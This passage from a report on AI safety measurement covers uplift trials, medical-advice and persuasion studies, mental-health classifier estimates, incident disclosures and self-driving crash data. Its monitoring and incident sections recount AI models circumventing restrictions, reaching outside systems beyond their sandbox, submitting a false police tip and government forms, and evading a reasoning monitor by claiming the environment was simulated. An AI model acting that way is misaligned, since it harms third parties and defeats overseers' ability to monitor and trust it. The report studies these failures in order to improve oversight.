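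The trial did not measure real-world outcomes. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or equip a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying out one project from start to finish. Newer models have since replaced all the AI models they used, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which became available partway through the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

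### Anthropic's expert exercises

Scores on the VCT have kept rising since the trial. Anthropic reported 0.58 for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, more than two and a half times the expert average. At this level, the test no longer clearly separates the company's leading models. Mythos 5 scored higher than Opus 5 on Anthropic's updated version of the test (0.59 to 0.55), but Opus 5 scored higher on the older version (0.59 to 0.56). Anthropic doesn't regard these differences as meaningful.

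The company plans to drop another automated biology test, which asks a model to design DNA fragments that would get past DNA suppliers' screening. It is concerned that a good score may be weak evidence that the design would work biologically. The test can overstate a model's ability on one item, when the automated grader passes a design that wouldn't produce a functioning virus, and understate it on another, when the grader rejects a valid approach it doesn't recognise.

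Anthropic also watches people work with its models on long tasks. For Mythos 5.1, it paired five biologists with specialists in using AI and gave the teams 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. This draws on some of the same skills as planning an attack, but doesn't require anyone to design a weapon. Teams with plant-disease specialists scored slightly higher than those with general microbiologists, but graders couldn't reliably tell which kind of team had written a plan. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

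The exercises for Claude Mythos 5.2 had more participants. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards in his newsletter, quotes the main results. One scenario was about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare-earth elements, and each had 16 participants. Thirteen in the first and 14 in the second said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submitted work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Opus 5.5. Yet no report from any of these exercises scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

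The time estimate nearly doubled between the two models, but the plans remained mostly unworkable. Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 highly capable at supporting literature reviews and computational analysis, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. The feasibility scores suggest that the model sped up parts of the work without supplying the judgement a successful project needs. Someone who saw only the 15-day estimate might miss this and conclude that the model could replace a specialist.

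These exercises come closer to real use than a written test does, because people have to ask for help, choose among the model's suggestions and combine them into a plan. They are weaker evidence of uplift than Hong's trial. The 15 days are the graders' estimate, not the time a team without the model took, and participants were judging their own dependence on a tool they had just used. Such beliefs changed during Hong's trial, where people with AI models became less convinced that the models helped and people without them became more convinced that they would have helped. Anthropic's teams also produced written plans, which nobody tested in a laboratory.

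The expert reviews of Mythos 5.1 support one of Hong's explanations for the gap. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model's advice tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. Reviewers found errors of up to a factor of ten when the model scaled up a procedure, and some of its yield and dose figures were guesses. Raters also disagreed about how much the model helped. Two chemistry experts considered its help comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero, meaning it offered nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search.

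With so few reviewers, one person can considerably change the overall result. This matters because Anthropic relied mostly on work of this kind when it judged that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts who create novel weapons, as an outside review by MCNAIR points out. Mowshowitz agrees with the equivalent judgement about Mythos 5.2, but doubts that the method would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

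### Medical advice for the public

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues measured how much of an AI model's medical knowledge reaches the user. Their randomised study had 1,298 participants in the United Kingdom. Participants read medical scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three AI models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, while a control group used any source they liked. All three models date from 2024 and have since been superseded.

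Bean and colleagues also gave the situations directly to the models. On average, the models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure.

People left out symptoms the model needed, and when a model did mention a relevant condition, they often failed to include it in their final answer. Neither problem arises in a test that gives the model the full written case. A higher score on medical questions therefore may not help the public much unless the model also gets better at asking for missing details and making its main advice hard to overlook.

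Standard medical questions didn't predict these failures, and neither did simulated conversations, in which another AI model played the patient. The result for simulated conversations is a reason for caution about safety tests that rely on simulated users, as some of Anthropic's do.

The study measured decisions about imaginary illnesses. A person with real chest pain can notice a new symptom, feel how bad the pain is and return to the chatbot an hour later, but may also panic. The gap might be narrower or wider with real patients, and newer models that ask better questions might narrow it.

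### Clinicians in Nairobi

A study of GPT-4o with professional users had a more favourable result. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs clinics in Nairobi, evaluated AI Consult, a tool that works within a clinic's electronic records. It checks the clinician's notes and decisions at important points in a visit and raises an alert when it detects a possible mistake. The clinician still decides what to do.

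The study covered 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics and compared clinicians who had AI Consult with clinicians who did not. Independent physicians reviewed visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. From this, the researchers projected that it would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year at Penda. They also asked patients how they felt afterwards and found no statistically significant difference between the groups.

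Errors in care are closer to patient outcomes than exam scores are, but they aren't themselves illness or death. Many patients in primary care recover even after a mistake, so a real reduction in errors might have only a small effect on how many say they feel better. The reviewers also had to rely largely on clinicians' notes, which AI Consult prompts clinicians to complete, so part of the improvement could reflect better records. OpenAI developed the model, so it had an interest in the result, although the independent reviewers provide some protection against bias.

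A test of GPT-4o's medical knowledge could have correctly indicated that the model could help clinicians, but not how much, because that depended on the product and the workplace. Penda had previously used fixed decision trees, which didn't handle the variety of its cases well, and then an earlier AI assistant. Staff wanted the new version to alert clinicians at the right moments, but not so often that they would start to ignore the alerts. The researchers concluded that the reduction in errors required both this design and an active effort to get clinicians to use the tool. GPT-4o has since been superseded, but clinicians would also start to ignore alerts from a newer model if it interrupted them too often.

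GPT-4o was also one of the models in the study by Bean and colleagues, where members of the public gained no measurable benefit. The two studies used different tasks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of expertise. Still, the clinicians had advantages over the public. They had examined the patient and could reject a bad suggestion. They also knew which details to record, and the tool worked from their notes, so it didn't depend on a patient to decide what to mention.

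### Persuasion and real donations

In persuasion, by contrast, AI models did better against people than some earlier tests had suggested. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis later. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters who had competed at world championships. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own topics, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses.

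The final experiment measured behaviour as well as opinion. AI systems and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm each tried to persuade people to give real money to Save the Children, and the AI systems were more than three times as effective. A donation counts as an outcome here because money changed hands as a result of the conversation. But the text chat may have favoured the AI systems, because canvassers often rely on their voice, their appearance and their reading of the other person's reactions, and they could use none of these.

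Hackenburg and colleagues traced the advantage to how much information the AI systems could supply quickly. When they limited an AI system to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. This suggests a weakness in tests that compare written arguments of similar length, which remove most of the advantage an AI system has in a live conversation.

Early developer tests of persuasion compared written arguments by AI models with written arguments by people. In 2024, Anthropic asked people how far they agreed with a claim before and after they read a short argument for it, and found no statistically significant difference in persuasiveness between arguments by Claude 3 Opus and arguments by people. OpenAI's system card for o1, published the same year, compared the model's arguments with replies from an online debating forum and placed them at around the 80th to 90th percentile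 of human replies. Both tests correctly indicated that AI models could persuade people, but neither showed a clear lead over the best human persuaders. The models tested were much older than the systems available in 2026, so it isn't possible to tell how much of any difference from newer results comes from the test format and how much from progress in the models.

In one newer test, Anthropic scored how well a version of Claude Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. That version was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. The test can show whether a model is becoming more useful to someone who wants to organise propaganda, but not whether members of the public would change their minds or donate money. The results are therefore compatible with those of Hackenburg and colleagues, but don't confirm them.

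### Why the error has no constant sign

The table compares what we would have expected from tests of the models with what happened when people were involved. The biology and health rows cover superseded models, and the persuasion study predates the models released in the second half of 2026.

| Study | Models | What tests suggested | What happened with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Mid-2025 models, including o3 | Better virology knowledge than experts | No clear gain in finished work; a modest benefit is likely |
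| Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | A relevant condition named in 94.9% of cases | No gain over the control group |
| *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* | GPT-4o | Useful medical knowledge | 16% fewer diagnostic errors; no clear change in how patients felt |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | AI systems available by June 2026 | In earlier tests of older models, roughly human-level persuasion | More than three times as effective as canvassers at raising donations |

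Tests don't always overstate what people can do with a model, so readers can't simply adjust every result downward. The biology trial and the study of medical advice to the public suggest that tests overstate it, but the persuasion results don't. In the Nairobi study, a model's knowledge did carry over into patients' care when trained staff used the model through a suitable product.

How closely results in use match test results depends largely on the person using the model. In a written test, the model gets a complete question and its answer counts as the result. A novice may ask the wrong question or believe a wrong answer, so part of the model's ability is lost. An expert can supply missing facts and correct mistakes, so the person and the model together may do better than either alone. In persuasion, less of the model's ability is lost because the model does the whole task itself and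 the other person only has to respond.

The comparison group also matters. The VCT compares a model with experts, while Hong's trial compared novices who had a model with novices who had the internet. A model can outscore experts on a written test and still add little to what a search engine provides. In the trial, 55.3% of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, so even a perfect assistant could have raised the success rate by a factor of only 1.8. When most people fail without a model, as they did in the full sequence, a model could make a larger difference.

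An inflated test score can make a model look either more dangerous or safer than it is, depending on what the test measures. If a virology test overstates how much a model helps a beginner, the developer will probably overestimate the danger and may restrict the model more than necessary. An inflated medical score makes a chatbot look safer than it is, because people may rely on it without being able to draw out or interpret its advice. The lower scores in early persuasion tests would also lead readers to underestimate a risk, because those tests left out the speed and volume of a live conversation. To correct a score, a developer would need to know who will use the model, for what task, and what those people would do without it.

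## How harm and misbehaviour are measured after release

After release, a developer can learn from its conversation logs who uses a model and what they ask, which it previously had to guess. Other evidence is held outside the developer's control, in police files, hospital records and court records, for example. Most methods for quantifying this evidence measure behaviour in use, and very few measure outcomes.

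### Classifiers run over real conversations

Large developers have far more conversations than people could read, so they use classifiers, which are programs that sort conversations or messages into categories. The developer supplies the conversations and a written definition of what to look for, and the classifier counts the matches.

OpenAI's mental-health estimates of October 2025 came from a system of this kind. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Using a figure of roughly 800 million weekly users, The Decoder calculated that this meant about 560,000 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups.

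OpenAI says that the three groups overlap, so adding them together would count some people twice. Readers also can't multiply a weekly figure by 52 to get a yearly total. The number of people who wrote about suicide over a year would be 1.2 million if they were the same people every week, and about 62 million if they were different people every week. The share also depends on whether OpenAI counts people or messages. It found possible signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05% of messages, a third of the share for users, even though the definition for messages was broader and included implicit signs.

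Classifier error makes the true number of people uncertain too. As with automated graders, false alarms can outnumber real cases when the real cases are rare. In its announcement, OpenAI gave neither the share of real cases that its system finds nor the rate of false alarms. If *p* is the true share of users in the category, *r* the share of real cases that the classifier finds, and *f* the share of other users whom it flags by mistake, then:

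flagged share = *r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

OpenAI's published figure of 0.15% of users could correspond to very different true shares, depending on the classifier's errors. If a hypothetical classifier finds 80% of real cases and wrongly flags seven in every 10,000 other users, the true share is about 0.10%, or 800,000 people, and nearly half of the flagged users are false alarms. If another hypothetical classifier finds only half of the real cases but raises no false alarms, the true share is 0.30%, or 2.4 million people. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its definitions and methods develop, so a later rise or fall might not reflect any change among users.

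Even a perfect classifier would not show what happened to the people it flagged. Someone who stops writing to ChatGPT about suicide may have found help, switched to another chatbot or died, and OpenAI's logs would look the same in all three cases.

### What OpenAI has reported since

ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which relays an investigation by the Wall Street Journal. Applying the 2025 share of 0.15% to that total gives 1.35 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning. This assumes the share stayed the same, although OpenAI changed both the model and its safeguards during the year. News coverage has continued to use the 2025 shares. tportal's *OpenAI uvodi sustav upozorenja za mentalno zdravlje u ChatGPT-u*, a Croatian report from May 2026, quoted them when OpenAI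 began letting adults name a trusted contact for it to alert if the user seems at serious risk of self-harm.

Under the trusted-contact scheme, automated systems flag a conversation and a small team of trained reviewers decides whether to send the alert. The share of flagged conversations that the reviewers reject would give OpenAI an estimate of how often the system raises false alarms, but not of how many people it misses.

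Some of the newer figures are test results. OpenAI reported that its newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. The 2025 estimate that inadequate answers about suicide had become 65% rarer in live conversations is closer to real use. But it measures a change in ChatGPT's behaviour, and the effect on users could be much larger or smaller. Removing bad answers would prevent little harm if most people ignored them, but it could save lives if a few of them reached people who were close to acting. Users who receive only acceptable answers may also come to rely on the chatbot instead of friends or treatment.

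OpenAI's first report on teenage users, published on 7 October 2026, similarly doesn't show what effect its break reminders have. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, fewer than 2% of teenagers chat for more than three hours straight. In nearly half of the teenage conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Some of them would have done so anyway, so OpenAI would have to compare these conversations with similar ones without a reminder to find the reminder's effect. To find the effect on health, it would have to follow the teenagers themselves.

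On the same day, the non-profit Common Sense Media published tests in which it posed as teenagers on more than a dozen accounts. It found that ChatGPT often alerted parents late, or not at all, to conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI objected that the safeguards can take hours to become active after a parent and a teenager link their accounts. Common Sense Media replied that it had linked some accounts for long enough, and that none of those produced a timely alert. OpenAI could check its logs to see how quickly real parents receive alerts, but only the families know whether an alert led a parent to get help.

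### Tests built from real conversations

Developers also test new models on past conversations from live traffic, or on scenarios based on them. The questions then resemble what people ask, which answers part of the criticism of artificial benchmarks. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use Claude, and WildBench, a benchmark from the research institute AllenAI, as promising steps in this direction. It also cites a review which found that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI considered how people and the model interact.

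OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in a test of long conversations built from real-world scenarios, but it had again deliberately chosen hard cases.

When an evaluator replays a stored conversation with a new model, the user's later messages still respond to what the old model wrote. If the new model asks a good question early on, the stored messages won't answer it, and the test may miss the improvement. Evaluators can avoid this by having another AI model play the user, but then the conversation is no longer real. Stored conversations also leave out uses that have emerged since, such as giving a model hours of work to do on a computer.

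### Monitoring inside the company

Developers can observe this kind of work closely among their own staff, who often use models before the public does. In a risk report covering Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic listed informal monitoring by employees during ordinary use, automated checks on use of its programming tool Claude Code, and checks on proposed software changes. Such monitoring can measure how often a model misbehaves in real work. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, monitors detected the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (individual outputs) and behaving in a clearly dishonest way in fewer than 0.0002%.

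A rate of 0.0002% is two in a million, or 200 cases in 100 million completions. Readers need the total number of completions to work out how many cases there were. The rate also includes only the misbehaviour that the monitors detected.

Events in 2026 showed how much monitors can miss. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic then carried out a search and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models were taking part in cybersecurity exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

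That search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a group that should have been included. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate. The missing group contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

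The incident rate depends heavily on which search supplies the denominator. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, although the models behaved no better, because the wider search included a great deal of work in which such an incident was very unlikely. Measuring the risk of cybersecurity exercises would require a rate for those exercises alone.

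Anthropic also tested whether newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Monitors designed to block actions as they happen caught them reliably. Another type, which checks the model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the most serious incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed.

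### What incident disclosures reveal, and when

Less serious misbehaviour took longer to become known. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds. Claude models had run commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request, and wrote that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

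Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a page about an unsolved homicide. It sent the Philadelphia police a tip claiming to remember someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions had forbidden logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic interpreted the transcript as showing that the model was making up example content and not trying to deceive anyone. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* adds that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website, and that officials considered none of them.

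Such disclosures show that a kind of failure is possible and how it happened, which a rate can't do. They can also come long after the event, as the table shows for three incidents from 2026. Medicare, in the second row, is the American public health insurance programme for older people.

| Event | When it happened | When the developer knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | January | August | Public disclosure on 9 September |
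| OpenAI's agents accessed a Medicare portal | June | August | Report to the government on 10 September |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | Notice to the police in the week of 9 October |

Part of each delay passed before the developer knew, and better monitoring can shorten that part. The rest depends on the company's decisions and on its legal duties, which a later section covers. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". On the day of Anthropic's report, Trump administration officials said that they now required AI companies to notify affected parties, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

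The developer may not be able to judge the harm alone. Anthropic's transcript showed that Claude had sent the tip, but only the police could report that their system had flagged it as spam and that it never reached the centre that handles live information. The police also took the event more seriously than the phrase "minimal real-world impact" suggests, because an AI system had presented invented information as coming from someone who knew about a killing. The White House referred to "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems" in a statement quoted in Ghaffary's article, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. These judgements can all be accurate, because the conduct caused little damage but could have caused more.

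A developer's first account of an incident may also need correcting. In July, Anthropic described its three cybersecurity incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models had apparently believed their targets were part of a simulation. By September, after experiments with the transcripts, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. It acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

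The number of incidents a company reports depends on what it looks for. In late August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that automated monitors had found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox in evaluations run with the company's own sandbox tools. Claude had sent the false tip six weeks earlier, but submitting a form on an ordinary website is not a sandbox escape. Anthropic is still reviewing transcripts and says it will report further cases, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*. The total may therefore rise even if the models' conduct improves. Anthropic also found that its new blocking tools stopped every reported case, which is encouraging but is weaker evidence about cases nobody has found yet.

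Incidents can also expose gaps in pre-release tests. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misbehaviour this severe because it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since built such a test, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The two newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in the test. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying these rates to the real world.

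### Reports from investigators, users and the public

Threat-intelligence reports describe cases of misuse that investigators found by examining suspicious accounts. An investigator can link many accounts to one group, which a classifier looking at single conversations may fail to do. But the most careful offenders are the least likely to appear in these reports, and the investigator sees only the part of a crime that took place on the developer's own service. A fraudster might use one company's model to write messages, another's to translate them and a bank transfer to collect the money. The developer then knows that someone attempted fraud but not how much the victim lost, which the victim's bank knows.

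User reports can include information that no log contains, such as whether someone fell ill after following a piece of advice. They work best when people can recognise the harm. A customer notices when an AI agent deletes files, but a person whose delusion a chatbot has encouraged may be grateful for the conversations. Relatives may see the danger first but often have no access to the account. The number of complaints also rises when a company makes its reporting button easier to find or when a case appears in the news.

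Public incident databases gather reports from many sources so that researchers can look for patterns across companies. The AI Incident Database, for example, relies largely on press coverage. It therefore records dramatic events better than common minor ones, and an event may appear several months late or never. Researchers can't calculate an incident rate from these reports without knowing how much the systems were used.

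Incomplete reports can still be valuable, as they have been in medicine. Weidinger and colleagues describe how the American database of adverse events after vaccination helped to reveal myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, as a side effect of COVID-19 vaccines. The finding led to a warning and an adjusted dosage recommendation for the group most affected, males aged 12 to 17. Doctors, patients and manufacturers all contribute to such systems, and the law requires some events to be reported. A cluster of reports does not prove that a product caused an illness, but researchers can investigate it by comparing people who received the product with people who did not.

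### Following up the people affected

Such comparisons are mostly missing for chatbots. The Wall Street Journal counted at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting linked to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025, and at least 13 lawsuits alleging harm from GPT-4o. Digital Trends notes that some of the cases involved models other than GPT-4o, and that these links don't show that a chatbot caused each one.

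ChatGPT has so many users that such counts are hard to interpret. If its 800 million users died by suicide at roughly the worldwide rate, about nine per 100,000 a year, there would be about 72,000 suicides among them each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. If ChatGPT raised or lowered that rate by 1%, it would cause or prevent about 720 deaths a year, but neither effect would be visible in a list of seven cases. ChatGPT might have played no part in some of the seven, and it might have contributed to hundreds of other deaths that no journalist or lawyer connected with it.

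To estimate the effect, researchers would have to follow a whole group of users from the start, including those who came to no harm. A developer could give a new safeguard to some randomly chosen users a few weeks before the others, then ask those who had agreed to take part how they were. Researchers came close to this design in the trial of an AI tool in Nairobi clinics, where they asked patients how they felt after their visits. With permission, researchers could also check health records, which would cover some people who stop answering surveys.

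Such studies are slow and raise difficult privacy questions. People in crisis are among the least likely to reply to a survey, so the results could make a product look safer than it is. Deaths are rare even in a high-risk group, so researchers would probably have to study more frequent events, such as contact with a crisis service or admission to hospital. A rise in calls to crisis services could mean that more people are in distress or that more people are finding help. Weidinger and colleagues call for more long-term studies of people who use AI systems, and note that few researchers have published any.

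### Crashes per mile

Self-driving cars are one technology with public outcome data. An early measure was the number of disengagements, which are moments when the human safety driver takes over or the software gives up control. For years, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report them. Like many AI safety metrics, the count records how a system behaved but not whether anyone was hurt. Most disengagements didn't involve a crash, and a company could lower its count by choosing easier roads or telling drivers to wait longer before intervening.

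Crashes per mile are a much closer measure of what passengers and pedestrians care about. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same cities.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
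| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

Over the whole distance, the rates for any reported injury correspond to about 180 crashes for Waymo and just over 1,000 for human drivers.

To calculate the human benchmark, Waymo leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes, because the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that 32% of crashes with injuries are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6. Waymo's cars would still have a lower injury rate than human drivers, but their advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. Outsiders can check this because Waymo states its assumptions.

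Outside groups have also studied Waymo's crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's rate was higher than that of human drivers. Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes one by one. In the crash that was arguably most clearly the company's fault, a wheel came off, which is a mechanical failure rather than a driving software error. Waymo's published rates include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

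Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), so its results may not apply elsewhere. An amended federal reporting order also took effect after 16 June 2025 (Waymo, 2025). If such an amendment changes which crashes companies must report, the number of reported crashes can change even if the cars drive the same way.

Chatbots lack several things that make these comparisons possible, including a simple denominator. Crashes can be counted per mile because every mile driven on a city street carries some risk of a crash. Many chatbot conversations, such as those about recipes, carry no risk of suicide, so a useful denominator for suicide would be the number of conversations with people at risk. Developers can only estimate that number with the imperfect classifiers described above.

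Companies that run self-driving cars must also report crashes to NHTSA, including minor ones, and the agency can investigate if the reports seem inconsistent. AI developers have mostly decided for themselves what to look for and when to publish it. A crash is a clear event, with a time, a place and often a police report, and it is easy to tell whether an airbag deployed. Harm from a chatbot is harder to identify. The clinicians in OpenAI's study often disagreed about whether a single answer was undesirable, and it is much harder to judge whether months of conversation made someone's illness worse. There is no baseline comparable to human drivers either, because nobody keeps records of what happens to people in distress who turn to a friend, a search engine or no one at all.

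Some AI risks are more like those of cars than others. When an AI agent enters a system without permission, submits a false form or deletes a customer's files, the event is fairly clear and usually leaves a record. A developer could report the number of such events per million tasks, separately for each kind of task, and let an outside body inspect the records. It might also be possible to compare these rates with the rates of similar mistakes by employees doing the same work. Publishing such rates would give a much better guide to safety than the present mixture of percentages and single incidents.

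### Harms too rare to count

Outcome data is weakest for the worst harms, as is already visible in Waymo's figures. In the Atlanta area, its cars have driven 8.6 million miles without a crash involving serious injury or death. At the human benchmark rate, drivers would average about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, but would have none about 15% of the time by chance, so Atlanta's record is weak evidence on its own. In Los Angeles, Waymo has driven 67 million miles without such a crash. The rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on its rate there at about 0.045 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15.

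Waiting will not provide comparable evidence about AI-assisted catastrophes. Suppose one model creates a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year and another creates a 20% chance. The first would have a 98% chance of a clean record after a year, and the second an 80% chance. A year without a catastrophe would therefore do little to distinguish them, although one is ten times as dangerous. By the time there was enough data to tell them apart, the harm that the measurement was meant to help prevent would probably have happened. Data from past years would also come from less capable models, so it might not apply to the latest one.

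Aircraft designers face a similar problem and use simulations before anyone flies. Weidinger and colleagues argue for combining such early tests with monitoring after release, so that each improves the other. In medicine, reports that some devices failed more often for some racial groups led American regulators to issue guidance on who should take part in trials of new devices. AI developers can likewise use common failures to check their tests. If a test poorly predicts minor incidents, which developers can count, they have reason to distrust similar tests for major incidents.

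## How safety metrics are chosen and what the published reports leave out

Developers can check their safety tests against common, minor failures only if they test for those failures, and outsiders can repeat the check only if the developer publishes the figures. Before releasing a system card, a developer decides which risks to test, which test will represent each risk, which version of the model to use and what to compare it with. It also decides how to combine the results, when to retire an old test and how much to publish. These choices can mislead readers even when the developer makes them all in good faith.

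### Which risks get a test

The risks that developers describe only partly match recorded harms. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected the model cards that were on Hugging Face, a website where companies and individuals share AI models, as of July 2024. Of 461,181 cards, only 64,116 (14%) had a section on risks or limitations. About 85% of those sections contained no real information, mostly because the author had left the website's template unfilled. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract risks from the rest and had 2,863 after removing duplicates. They compared these with 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database.

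Developers wrote mainly about technical problems such as bias, safety failures and the limits of the model, which covered more than half of the recorded harms. But the largest share of incidents involved malicious use and misinformation, which developers and researchers both mentioned too rarely. Rao and colleagues think this is because such harms depend on unpredictable human behaviour. A developer can find biased answers by examining a model on its own, but cannot see how a fraudster will later use it.

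The comparison is rough, partly because the incident database depends on press coverage. GPT-4o sorted the risks and agreed with human judgement on 84% of a sample of 50. Many of the cards come from individuals, whose habits may differ from those of companies that publish long system cards.

The most popular models appear to have fuller documentation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim et al., 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card, and 376 had fields specifically about safety. Those fields often contain only general warnings, such as that the model may produce harmful content. They omit how the developer tested the model, what failures it saw and under what conditions the safeguards stop working. Within the sample, the developer's identity predicted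 how much a card said about safety and other governance matters, but the number of downloads did not. The study measured this by counting keywords, so a long disclaimer could score as well as a description of actual testing.

Developers document some subjects less fully than others. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scored the public documentation of 50 open and closed models. Software searched the web for information on each subject, and three language models voted on whether it was detailed, superficial or absent. The largest losses were 148 points for deceptive behaviour, 124 for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and 116 for child safety. Each of these subjects was worth up to 200 points, four per model, so the documentation missed about three-quarters of the points available for deception.

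The weights affect this ranking. Mamirov and colleagues gave only one point to the results of red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, so those results could lose at most 50 points. But they gave chemical and biological risks five points, and those still lost less than deception. An automated search can also miss a document that exists.

The gap in child safety is especially clear for image and video generators. In *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) checked the public cards of 14 widely used generators, chosen from popularity rankings. Five of the generators, including Midjourney and Grok Imagine, had no card. Among the nine that did, only OpenAI's cards for Sora and Sora 2 reported an evaluation aimed at child sexual abuse material (CSAM). OpenAI's card for DALL-E 3 covered explicit content in general,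 and the other six reported nothing on children, explicit content or abuse material.

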